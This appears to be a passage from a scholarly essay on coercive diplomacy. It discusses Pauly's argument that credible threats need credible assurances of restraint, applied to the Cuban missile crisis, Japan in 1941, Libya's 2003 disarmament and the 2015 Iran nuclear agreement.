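Other scholars argue that an opponent may fully believe a threat and still defy it, because it expects to suffer whether or not it complies. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) hold that a coercer needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat, and that its power and reputation for restraint determine whether the opponent believes the promise.

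Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, develops the idea through four cases in which states tried to stop another country's nuclear weapons programme. He uses the term coercive assurance for the promise not to carry out a threat if the target complies. He argues that the steps that make a threat more believable often make this promise less believable, and calls this the assurance dilemma. For example, a government that recruits allies to tighten sanctions may no longer be able to lift them by itself.

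Pauly gives several reasons why even a sincere coercer may punish an opponent that complies. The coercer may have attached several demands to the same punishment. South Africa's leaders, for example, expected no relief for nuclear concessions, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. An ally or a legislature may want more than the coercing government does and have its own means of punishing the opponent. The opponent's concessions may also reveal past misconduct and provoke new demands. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings in the 1990s support Pauly's view that the opponent's expectations matter. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and Iraq stopped making concessions.

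Much of this is already in George's work. He warned that an opponent may doubt a promised carrot, and he and Simons noted that the opponent may want precise terms to protect it against further demands. Jakobsen had also observed that a coercer must frighten and reassure its opponent at the same time. Pauly mainly adds the trade-off between threat and promise and a firm distinction between assurances and carrots. A carrot gives the opponent something extra, while an assurance makes the punishment depend on its behavior. On this view, lifting sanctions in return for compliance ends a punishment and is not a reward.

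The distinction changes how Pauly reads the Cuban missile crisis. Levy credits George as one of the first to argue that Kennedy was willing to make substantial concessions. Documents released later proved George right, and the concessions included a secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Pauly accepts this history but thinks Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more. He cites research in Russian archives by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's terms without the removal of the missiles from Turkey.

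That evidence weakens the case that the missile trade was the decisive carrot, but it does not show that the US pledge not to invade Cuba was purely an assurance. The United States had sponsored the Bay of Pigs invasion before any missiles reached Cuba, so a lasting pledge gave Moscow something it had lacked before the crisis, which makes the pledge a carrot as well in George's terms.

George and Simons stressed how much Washington demanded of Japan in 1941, whereas Pauly, following the historical work of Dale Copeland, stresses that the demands grew. Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions in late August, Roosevelt responded with two further conditions, and in late November the Americans added ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the oil embargo. The two explanations are compatible, and since the demands were both large and growing, this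 case can't show whether their size or their growth mattered more.

### Libya and Iran

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq, and many people concluded that the invasion had frightened Qaddafi into it. Pauly agrees that it made him more willing to consider a deal. But it also made him more afraid that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack, so he asked for assurances. The two governments kept possible spoilers out of the talks. They also showed Libyan officials what they had already learned about the programme by infiltrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, so that Libya would give away little by confessing.

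Jakobsen reaches a similar conclusion, drawing partly on a study of the case by Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock. An attempt from 1992 to 1997 combined sanctions with threats of regime change and failed. Between 1997 and 2003 the coercing powers used sanctions, implicit threats, carrots and assurances, and succeeded without explicitly threatening force during the negotiations. Jakobsen thinks their assurance that they would not seek regime change was crucial.

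The 1994 cases left open whether coercive diplomacy needs an ultimatum. Libya makes it harder to argue that it does, because Jakobsen lists no deadline there and the demand still succeeded. The case doesn't rule out a need for urgency, since the war in Iraq may have persuaded Qaddafi that he had little time. Libya also received both carrots and assurances, so the case can't separate their effects.

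A more recent example is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which six powers demanded limits on Iran's nuclear programme and intrusive inspections, and offered sanctions relief in return. President Obama's administration separated these demands from its complaints about missiles, terrorism and human rights, and agreed to legislation that limited Congress's power to block the relief. Pauly points out that Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had eased, which is hard to explain if threats alone produce concessions.

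Other explanations of the agreement with Iran emphasise the election of new leaders in both countries and the size of the incentives. The agreement also fits George's conditions fairly well. The coercing powers had a limited objective, broad international support and detailed settlement terms, and the narrower demand gave Iran less reason to resist.

An earlier Iranian concession is harder for Pauly to explain. In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, Iran secretly scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was only partial, and that an opponent will settle for a weaker assurance when the threatened punishment is more severe. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to disprove his claim that some assurance is always necessary. George and Simons warned against concluding that a threat was not credible just because it failed,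 and it would be equally circular to conclude that an assurance was good enough just because the opponent conceded. Pauly's argument is strongest where he has direct evidence of what the opponent expected, as he does for Saddam.

The coercing powers did not keep either bargain. American and British air power helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011, and the Trump administration reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. Pauly thinks broken promises make later ones harder to believe but not worthless, since Iran signed its agreement four years after Qaddafi's fall.
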